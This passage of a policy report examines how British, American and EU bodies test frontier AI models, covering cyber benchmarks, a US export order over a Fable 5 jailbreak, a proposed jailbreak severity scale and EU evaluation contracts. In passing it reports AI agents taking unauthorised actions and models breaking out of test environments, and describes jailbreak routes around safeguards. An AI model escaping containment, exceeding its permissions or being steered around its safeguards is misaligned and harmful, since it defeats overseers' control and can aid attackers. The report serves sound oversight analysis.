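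These are good reasons to keep such a model from the public and to insist on a secure laboratory, but weaker reasons to refuse a regulator altogether. Anthropic gave about 50 outside organisations access to Mythos Preview from the start, and Glasswing later grew to around 200, including NATO. It is hard to see why the EU's enforcement body would be a greater risk than all of those. Anthropic does have a stronger case in one respect, because a software company uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own products, while a regulator would want to provoke the model's worst behaviour, preferably with the safeguards off.

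A regulator without access to a model has to rely on the company's account, which could overstate or understate the risk. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the Commission might have spent months preparing for a threat that was mostly marketing. If Anthropic had underestimated the model, European hospitals and power companies would have had too little warning. AISI's test in April resolved much of this uncertainty for Britain. However, it did not directly test Anthropic's claim that AI models can surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, because AISI compared Mythos with other models and with an estimate of human working time.

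Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, another chair, called for rules on disclosure and oversight.

Restricting access to a model also delays attackers for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, attackers could expect an open equivalent between August and November 2026, though it may take longer because Mythos was ahead of the trend. Still, the EU spent much of its likely head start negotiating. A delay of a few weeks to build a secure laboratory would have been reasonable, but five months is difficult to justify on safety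 grounds, even allowing for the American restriction.

### Where AISI's findings go

In Britain, AISI's findings go mainly to ministers, security officials and the developers. Narayan said in April that the government had already taken action based on the Mythos tests. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence. In its Mythos report, AISI pointed readers to the centre's scheme for basic protections such as regular updates and access controls.

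Sometimes the findings reach the top of government. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's office published the letter the next day. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safety and oversight in 2027. A British minister can use a finding like this to argue for a treaty or a new law, but cannot use it to order a company to change its safeguards.

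Foreign regulators can read what AISI publishes. The Mythos report gives success rates, the number of runs, the token budgets and the main weaknesses of the ranges, which is enough to compare models. It does not let the AI Office check individual attempts, or see which prompts and tools AISI used to bring out the model's ability. The AI Office may be able to get such details from the developer, since its information requests could cover any test results that AISI shared with the company. It is unclear whether AISI's confidentiality terms would complicate such a request.

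The terms on which AISI may publish do not appear to be public either. It has announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but that gives little indication of whether a developer can delay or edit a test report. AISI's record suggests it has a fair amount of freedom. It ranked Mythos Preview against named competitors, and in August it reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. However, readers can't see what AISI left out, and some omissions would be justified because a full record of a successful attack would help criminals.

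A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month after AISI's August report. No evidence connects the two, and the White House's wish to test American models first explains the decision at least as well. But the next time AISI has bad findings to report about a model, its managers will know that the developer can refuse them access to the next one.

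AISI publishes Inspect, open-source software for building and running evaluations, so institutes without its access to models can still use its tools. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. If two laboratories run a test in the same software, they can more easily find out why their results differ. Evaluators still have to choose which tests to run, though, and a mistake in a widely used tool could affect many results at once.

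### What a government tester adds to the state of the art

AISI's work on Mythos gives the AI Office two ways to question a developer's tests. The Last Ones shows that testers can measure a whole attack, so a company that uses only single challenges has to explain why those are enough. AISI also found that models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens. If a developer stopped its own test at 10 million and reported that the model got halfway through a simulated network, the AI Office could ask why it stopped there.

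Eder and colleagues want this kind of outside evidence to count in deciding what is state of the art. AISI has published a paper describing The Last Ones in detail, so others can examine the method.

Even a strong test quickly becomes outdated. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and a month later Mythos Preview had solved both of AISI's ranges. AISI now plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A developer that adopts The Last Ones in 2027 may be using a method that its inventors have already replaced.

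AISI could design harder ranges without access to the newest models, and the AI Office could ask developers to run them. But it would be difficult to know whether a range was hard enough, and AISI would again have to rely on the developers to report the results.

Testers can always fall back on open-weight models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs Chinese models on its own secure computers without asking the developers. The centre is also building a testing platform with ENISA, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy and finance can try AI tools on mock networks. The centre's model tests do not focus mainly on safety and security, an official told Politico, but the same method would work for them. The drawback is that open models trail the leading companies' releases by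 four to seven months. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, a tester with only open models is working with roughly a third to a little over half of the capability those companies have already released.

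## The US testing center and the order against two Anthropic models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, does similar tests but is closer to politics. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. Like AISI, CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, but the Commerce Department can, and in June 2026 it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

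### A center with three names

The center started as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name evidently follows President Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects inside NASA. Nearly all the tests the center has published since 2025 carry the name CAISI.

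The center's mission has moved away from safety in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the US government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of "adversaries" and checks the adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence.

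The center also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU AI Act is an obvious candidate, so a European official who relies on CAISI's results relies on a body instructed to oppose some of the rules that official enforces. The measurements may still be sound, but the official has reason to check which models the center chose to test and what it compared them with.

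The White House has been getting more involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that in about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

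### Consent for closed models, a download for open ones

CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company has worked with the US government on such tests for nearly two years. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to expand this work by giving government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a "significant" amount of computing power.

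That is generous, but the promise covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and it does not specify who decides which models qualify. Anthropic could also withdraw the promise.

CAISI can put indirect pressure on developers through federal purchasing. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, it supports the evaluation of AI models during procurement. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but only if they want federal customers.

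None of this applies to an open-weight model. CAISI can download the weights, run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes and publish what it finds. It can also switch off the safeguards without the developer's help. In its summary of a test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, NIST (2026) notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts. A regulator judging such a model can largely skip asking whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

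The center's public record reflects this difference. In 2026 it published assessments of four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The joint pre-release test with the British listed on NIST's page for the center dates from when it was the AI Safety Institute. The center's reports now include American models mainly for comparison, and the Chinese models fall short of them.

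### The joint test of Kimi K3

The test of Kimi K3 illustrates the method. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The timing matters because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. However, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

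The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. To do this, it has to reach the faulty code, make the program crash, gain the ability to read and change memory, and finally run code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target.

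The second was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI also used on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable (US) models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
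| The Last Ones, complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The gap on The Last Ones is probably real despite the small number of attempts. If Kimi K3 were as capable as the model that succeeded seven times, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

The one complete attack is arguably the most important result for a regulator. It means Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, once somebody points it there and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and an attacker with the weights could keep trying, paying only for computing power.

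UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models, which makes the comparison of ability fair. But the public can use the American models only with those safeguards on, while Kimi K3 did not refuse any requests in the tests. A reader who looks only at the scores could conclude that the weaker model is safer.

CAISI published its next cyber assessment, of GLM-5.3, on 17 September. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

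Acting on such results is harder than getting them. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out that the AI Act's full duties apply to an open model once it poses systemic risk, but that copies of the model's files spread with no representative of the developer to hold responsible. The think tank suggests putting duties on the platforms that host the files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

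### How the choice of tests changes the gap

CAISI often sums up a model by how far it trails the leading ones. To do that, it has to combine many tests into one score. Its method draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each task gets a difficulty *d* and each model an ability *a*, and on CAISI's scale the chance of success works out as

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

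A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. A model 400 points better has ten times the odds, or a 91% chance. This lets testers put models on one scale even if the models did not all take the same tests. But the score reflects only the skills those tests measure, and Kimi K3's score is based on ExploitBench alone. The assessment therefore gives the model a wider margin of error.

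The choice of tests can change the result considerably. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But on The Last Ones, the one test that resembles a whole attack, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, while AISI had measured 16 for Opus 4.6 in the spring. Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on that test. So GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on CAISI's combined score and further behind on The Last Ones.

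According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek's technical report gave a more favourable picture of V4 Pro than CAISI's results did. Some of CAISI's tests are private, so DeepSeek can't check their quality.

CAISI's mission invites the obvious suspicion that it would exaggerate the American lead, and the Trump administration plainly used its work for political purposes in 2025. The administration ordered CAISI to compare DeepSeek with American models, according to MeriTalk. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and Lutnick said the report was clear "that American AI dominates". The comparison covered cost and adoption as well as security, though adoption has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

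The estimates from 2026 don't support the suspicion very well. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a figure from the research group Epoch AI, which can stand beside those from the two governments:

| Estimate by | Model | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
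| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The figures for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's rows come from counting the months since the release of the American model it matched. The US government's estimate of cyber ability is the least favorable to American companies. Political influence seems to have affected which models CAISI tests and how ministers describe the results more than the results themselves.

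### The order of 12 June

A US government order had the effect of taking Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, although it was narrower than the worldwide shutdown order CEPS described. CEPS wrote that the government acted over a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. As written, the order also covered foreign government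 testers, such as those at AISI.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter was an export control directive that cited national security authorities. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

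The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found that they could prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Amazon builds its own models and also sells Anthropic's through its cloud service, so it could both gain and lose from restrictions on Anthropic's models. It is not clear from Anthropic's account how Amazon's report reached the government.

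Anthropic said in a statement that same day that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). As the company understood it, the technique was mostly asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same, and all eight that it tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it. They included its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which no export order could have recalled. If these results are right, the order kept little from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while its most important product was offline, so it had an interest in the result.

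It is unclear whether the government tested anything before it acted. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The improved safeguards did not exist on 12 June, so CAISI must have examined them later. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI tested the old ones. If CAISI had already tested them and thought them strong, the department either didn't ask its own experts or overruled them. Otherwise, the department acted before CAISI had tested the safeguards.

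Acting first can be defensible. When a model can build cyberattacks and someone seems to have broken its safeguards, pausing it for a few days of testing does much less harm than a successful attack on a hospital would. This argument would have justified an order with a short time limit and the evidence attached, so that Anthropic could start on a fix that evening.

On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Lutnick said the two weeks had gone into ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

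By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. So by Anthropic's own account, customers lost some legitimate uses of the model to a safeguard against something much weaker models could do.

### When a broken safeguard is serious

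The dispute was largely about what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only these requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. The government has not published its reasoning, and there was no agreed scale for settling the dispute.

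Anthropic is now drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the last two, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The outcome would depend on how the scale weighs the criteria, which Anthropic had not said when it published the proposal.

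The first criterion compares what a jailbreak makes possible with what other models on the market can already do, so the same jailbreak can score lower as those models improve. A jailbreak that lets a beginner write an attack no other model can produce scores high. If an open-weight model can write the same attack six months later, an identical jailbreak in a new product scores low, although the beginner can do just as much damage. The "marginal-risk" clauses that the AI Office wants companies to use sparingly rest on similar reasoning.

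If the scale is widely adopted, four of the companies it applies to will have written the working definition of a serious safeguard failure. The scale would still be better than an order with no stated reason, and an outside body could test the scale's weights against real incidents. CAISI is the natural candidate to do this in the United States, since Anthropic has promised to let government testers examine its new safeguards.

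### American guidance and the European yardstick

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and European regulators have no duty to follow it. But the Code's definition of the state of the art can include methods from outside Europe. A public method from a respected measurement agency is easy to cite, and if a developer ignores it, the AI Office can ask what the developer did instead.

One draft document covers "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The center is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Testers typically measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the model. In an invented example, 10% of beginners complete a hacking task with only a search engine, 25% with an older open-weight model and 30% with the new one. The uplift is 20 percentage points against the search engine and 5 against the older model, and a developer would rather report the 5. If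 NIST's final text recommended one of these baselines, a company that used the other would have to defend its choice.

An earlier publication, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. That choice affects what a result means. For example, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so its success rate on those flaws is zero. But if the 41 flaws are treated as a sample of browser flaws in general, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. That rate would be high enough to be useful to an attacker with thousands of flaws to try.

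CAISI's tests can also become reference points, though their coverage is uneven. The center's examples of "demonstrable risks" do not include two of the Code's four mandatory risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Office will probably find much more American material on cyberattacks than on manipulation.

The AI Office will also find more on Chinese models than on the American ones it mostly has to supervise. The public learned the verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from one sentence in an Anthropic announcement, which didn't give the number of attempts, the methods or the success rate. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for whatever CAISI sent the company.

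## Experts hired and appointed by the European Commission

The Commission also pays for its own tests, so the AI Office does not have to wait for foreign governments to publish results. In 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. In June 2026 it appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. Contractors and panel members have separate jobs, but some organisations have links to both.

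### Six contracts

The tender was open by 2 May 2025, when MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives its value as €9,080,000. The Commission split the work into six contracts, or "lots". Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the budget for each lot.

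| Lot | Budget | Contractors that have announced a role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
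| 6. Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

The lead contractors for lots 2, 3, 4 and 6 do not appear to have announced themselves.

The first four lots match the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The fifth covers broader harms such as bias, discrimination and threats to free speech. The drafters of the Code took discrimination off the mandatory list, but the AI Office can still get some tests of its own through this contract. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes a project that runs until the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code.

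Lot 6 pays for software, cloud support and methods. Testers have to give an agent something to act on, such as a browser or an operating system, and record what it does over hundreds of steps. If every contractor built its own set-up, the AI Office would struggle to compare results across risks. The shared system will also have to contain the agents, which AISI failed to do when it tested Mythos 5 in July.

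The sums are small next to AISI's £100 million. The programme averages about €3 million a year over three years, and the first lot averages €600,000 a year for six organisations.

### From a workshop to a secret test

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the first lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), describes how the consortium divides the work ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). FAR.AI attacks models to find their weaknesses, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI does the risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp.

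The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, which describes how harm could occur and how likely each step is. They derive scenarios and thresholds from the risk model, then build tests that show whether an AI model has reached a threshold.

In an invented example, a workshop considers an attacker who has some scientific training and works alone. The experts estimate that, without AI, the attacker has a 50% chance of making a plan, a 40% chance of obtaining materials, a 5% chance of producing a weapon and a 50% chance of releasing it, so the whole attack would succeed 0.5% of the time. In one scenario, an AI model helps the attacker work out why production keeps failing. That raises the chance of successful production from 5% to 20%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 0.5% to 2%. The workshop decides that a model may at most double the original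 risk, which puts the threshold at a 10% chance of successful production.

Nobody can measure that chance directly, because it would mean letting people make the weapon. Instead, a contractor writes 100 questions about what goes wrong in comparable but harmless laboratory work and gives them to people with different levels of skill. People whom the experts would give a 10% chance of producing the weapon answer 45 correctly on average, so the AI Office treats a model that scores 45 as having reached the threshold. This assumes that the model could give a less skilled attacker the knowledge that the questions test. An uplift study could check that assumption, and the contracts allow the AI Office to order one.

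The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If they had put the unaided chance of production at 10%, the threshold would have been 20%, and a more capable model would have passed. The experts can also leave out a step. If they assume that models cannot help anyone obtain materials, nobody writes a test for that.

One of the contractors, SecureBio, will use existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill the gaps, and compare models with human experts (SecureBio, 2026). Developers already use the virology test, so the AI Office can hardly surprise them with it. But the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also calls for new tests that are "private to the Commission". A company can't train its model on questions it has never seen, or adjust its safeguards to block them. The tests could stay secret even after the AI Office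 has used them, because it can make a developer switch off logging during testing.

SecureBio had already won a contract for such tests from CAISI. This should make American and European results easier to compare, but if SecureBio has overlooked a biological threat, both governments may miss it.

Contractors will also brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter complained in 2025 that nobody had the job of following frontier AI. Several people now do this as part of their jobs, but they work for the contractors rather than the AI Office.

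### Who can sit on the Scientific Panel

The Commission took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It announced the members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could use its powers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have at least one national on the panel if a suitable person applies, and none may have more than three. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else.

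The European Commission's list of members includes 11 people from outside those 30 countries, among them two Americans, two Canadians and two Britons. The limit on outside members matters because many of the organisations that test advanced models are in the United States and Britain. The panel is full, but if a member from one of the 30 countries left, an American or British specialist could take the seat, which would bring the panel to its limit.

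Members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Throughout their term they may not be employees of such a company, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The qualification about contracts is sensible, since otherwise a paid subscription to ChatGPT might disqualify someone. But the rule has three gaps:

- It does not cover past jobs. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, two of the members, used to work at OpenAI.
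- It stops at the end of the term, so a member could join a developer the next day.
- It applies to the expert personally. If an evaluation company has a contract with a developer, the company's employees do not have one themselves.

The regulation handles the remaining conflicts mainly through disclosure. Each member declares any interest, their own or a close relative's, that might compromise their impartiality or reasonably appear to. The Commission must publish the declarations. Under Article 68 of the Act, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, the AI Office must also "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts.

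The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that this would be impossible because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also warned that companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a recent case about a medicine. An AI developer would presumably complain about an expert who worked for a rival or a campaign group, or who stood to earn money from stricter testing, rather than one who had been too close to the industry.

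The opposite worry is that a panel without practitioners would be useless. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* called for members with direct experience testing advanced models outside the companies that build them. It argued that earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists who were close to policy discussions but far from the technology.

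### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The second ground would be useful for a model that took less than 10^25 operations to train but is as capable as larger ones.

Members can start work on an alert without permission, but an alert needs more votes than any other request the regulation lets them make.

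| What members want | Who has to agree | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside parties | Three members ask, and the chair decides | Organise it, together with the Joint Research Centre |
| Documents from a developer | The member in charge of the task and at least 20 members | Refuse, giving reasons |
| A qualified alert | At least 31 members | Act on it or close it |

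The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert or a request for documents. The two weeks begin only when it has all the information it wants, so it can delay the deadline by asking further questions.

If the AI Office takes up an alert, it can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for measures such as stronger safeguards. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can also place the model in the systemic-risk category. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to explain why.

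The AI Office could do all of this without an alert. An alert adds pressure, because officials who close one know that a majority of their own scientific advisers saw a danger. It is less clear whether the public would also know. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the publication requirement does not mention alerts.

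An alert would be hardest to issue when the evidence is confidential. Suppose a member suspects that a company's unpublished tests show a model evading its monitors. The Commission would have to appoint the member as rapporteur, who leads the task, and 20 members would have to support a request for the documents. If the AI Office agreed, only the rapporteur and two contributors could read them. An alert would then need at least 28 votes from people who had not seen the evidence. The panel is therefore more likely to issue an alert about something its members can test themselves, such as an open-weight model, or about an incident that is already public.

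Panel members are not paid for raising an alert on their own initiative, because rapporteurs and contributors receive money only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member with a full-time university job would have to gather the evidence, write the alert and persuade 30 colleagues in their spare time. The regulation allows a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing. This could make it easier to win the panel's support, but the regulation does not specify whether the panel may use the procedure for alerts.

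### The meeting of 9 October

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, after models from several companies broke out of their test environments during the summer. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google had just disclosed such an incident and that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar ones.

According to the European Commission, the panel discussed these losses of control, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why), and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems).

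The Commission does not appear to have published any conclusions from the meeting, and no qualified alert has become public. The panel may still have had an effect. The AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so an adviser who suggested a better question in a meeting could have been more useful than a formal alert. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the 60 experts wanted stronger action.

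The panel next met on 23 November, in Brussels and online. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this as the panel's first in-person meeting, almost six months after the appointments.

### The Network of Evaluators

The AI Office also keeps a looser group of outside specialists, the Network of Evaluators. People and organisations joined by giving their consent at a workshop on 13 December 2024 or 28 April 2025. Unlike panel members, they do not need to be independent of developers.

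The April workshop led to the paper by Mougan and colleagues on proportionate testing, which appeared in *Science* in 2026. Half of its 22 authors worked for the European Commission, nine in the AI Office and two, according to the Commission, in its Joint Research Centre. Writing the paper was a good way for the officials to learn, because they had to set out an argument that reviewers could criticise and that developers can now read.

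In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office invited experts to another workshop, planned for 15 July. The Office wanted advice on what qualifications and independence to expect of the external evaluators developers hire under the Code. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential work on governing them. Members of the Network could use a shorter application.

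The people selected under these criteria know what good testing requires, but many would have to meet the resulting standard themselves. An established evaluator has reason to favour requirements that a new competitor can't meet, such as a long list of past projects. It may also prefer a definition of independence that doesn't depend on how much of its income comes from one developer.

The AI Office has since reported on the workshop but does not appear to have adopted formal requirements. A developer that claims it could not find a qualified evaluator is therefore applying a standard that no one has yet set.

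The workshop invitation also excluded the requirements for the Commission's own experts, both panel members and those who may evaluate models on its behalf. There is good reason to treat these experts separately, since they work under different articles of the Act. Still, the AI Office would be in an awkward position if it held a developer's testers to a stricter standard of independence than its own experts.

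### How many roles overlap

At least four of the 60 panel members have worked for organisations that test models for developers or are part of the contract programme. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung has been a director at GovAI, one of FAR.AI's subcontractors. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk has been a researcher at METR, both of which test models for developers.

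This count of ties is a minimum because it relies on the members' public careers. It includes past posts as well as current ones, so it does not measure current employment. Readers can check who still holds which job in the declarations of interest, which the Commission publishes alongside the members' biographies.

Four of the thirteen experts who wrote the Code are on the panel: Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Anderljung. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, was also still on the list of panel members that the Commission updated on 5 November. He would be advising the office from inside while belonging to a panel that is supposed to alert it from outside.

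Four people cannot control a vote that needs 31. According to the Commission, most members work in academia. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of them belong to it.

The Commission usually gives a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, whom it chooses partly for expertise. If the task is to advise on a test for biological risks, the best-qualified members may well be those whose colleagues write such tests, so one, two or all three of the people assigned could have this connection.

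### A small field, or one community?

The overlaps may exist because few people can do this work. Britain's technology department (DSIT) hired SaferAI, which is also in the consortium for the EU's first lot, to review AISI's methods for assessing risk. The contract notice from DSIT (2025) records a single bid, and Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists the reason as an "absence of competition for technical reasons".

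That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the department awarded the contract without advertising it, so nobody else knew to bid. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records 18 bids for another British contract in July 2025. Some may have been poor, but cybersecurity is a large industry with many firms that are paid to attack computer systems. Far fewer organisations know both how people might misuse biology and how to test an AI model. The claim that there is no alternative is therefore more convincing for the first lot than for the second.

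The less comfortable explanation is that one community defines the risks, writes the tests, advises the regulator on them and gets paid to run them. This can go wrong even if its members are honest. People who have spent years on catastrophic biological risks will tend to think those risks deserve more testing, and advising the regulator accordingly may bring work to their friends.

The experts are closely connected. According to the University of Cambridge, five panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work or used to work at the same research centre. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in the United States announced that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had joined the panel (CAIS, 2026). Other CAIS researchers helped SecureBio develop the virology test that it is now bringing into the Commission's framework.

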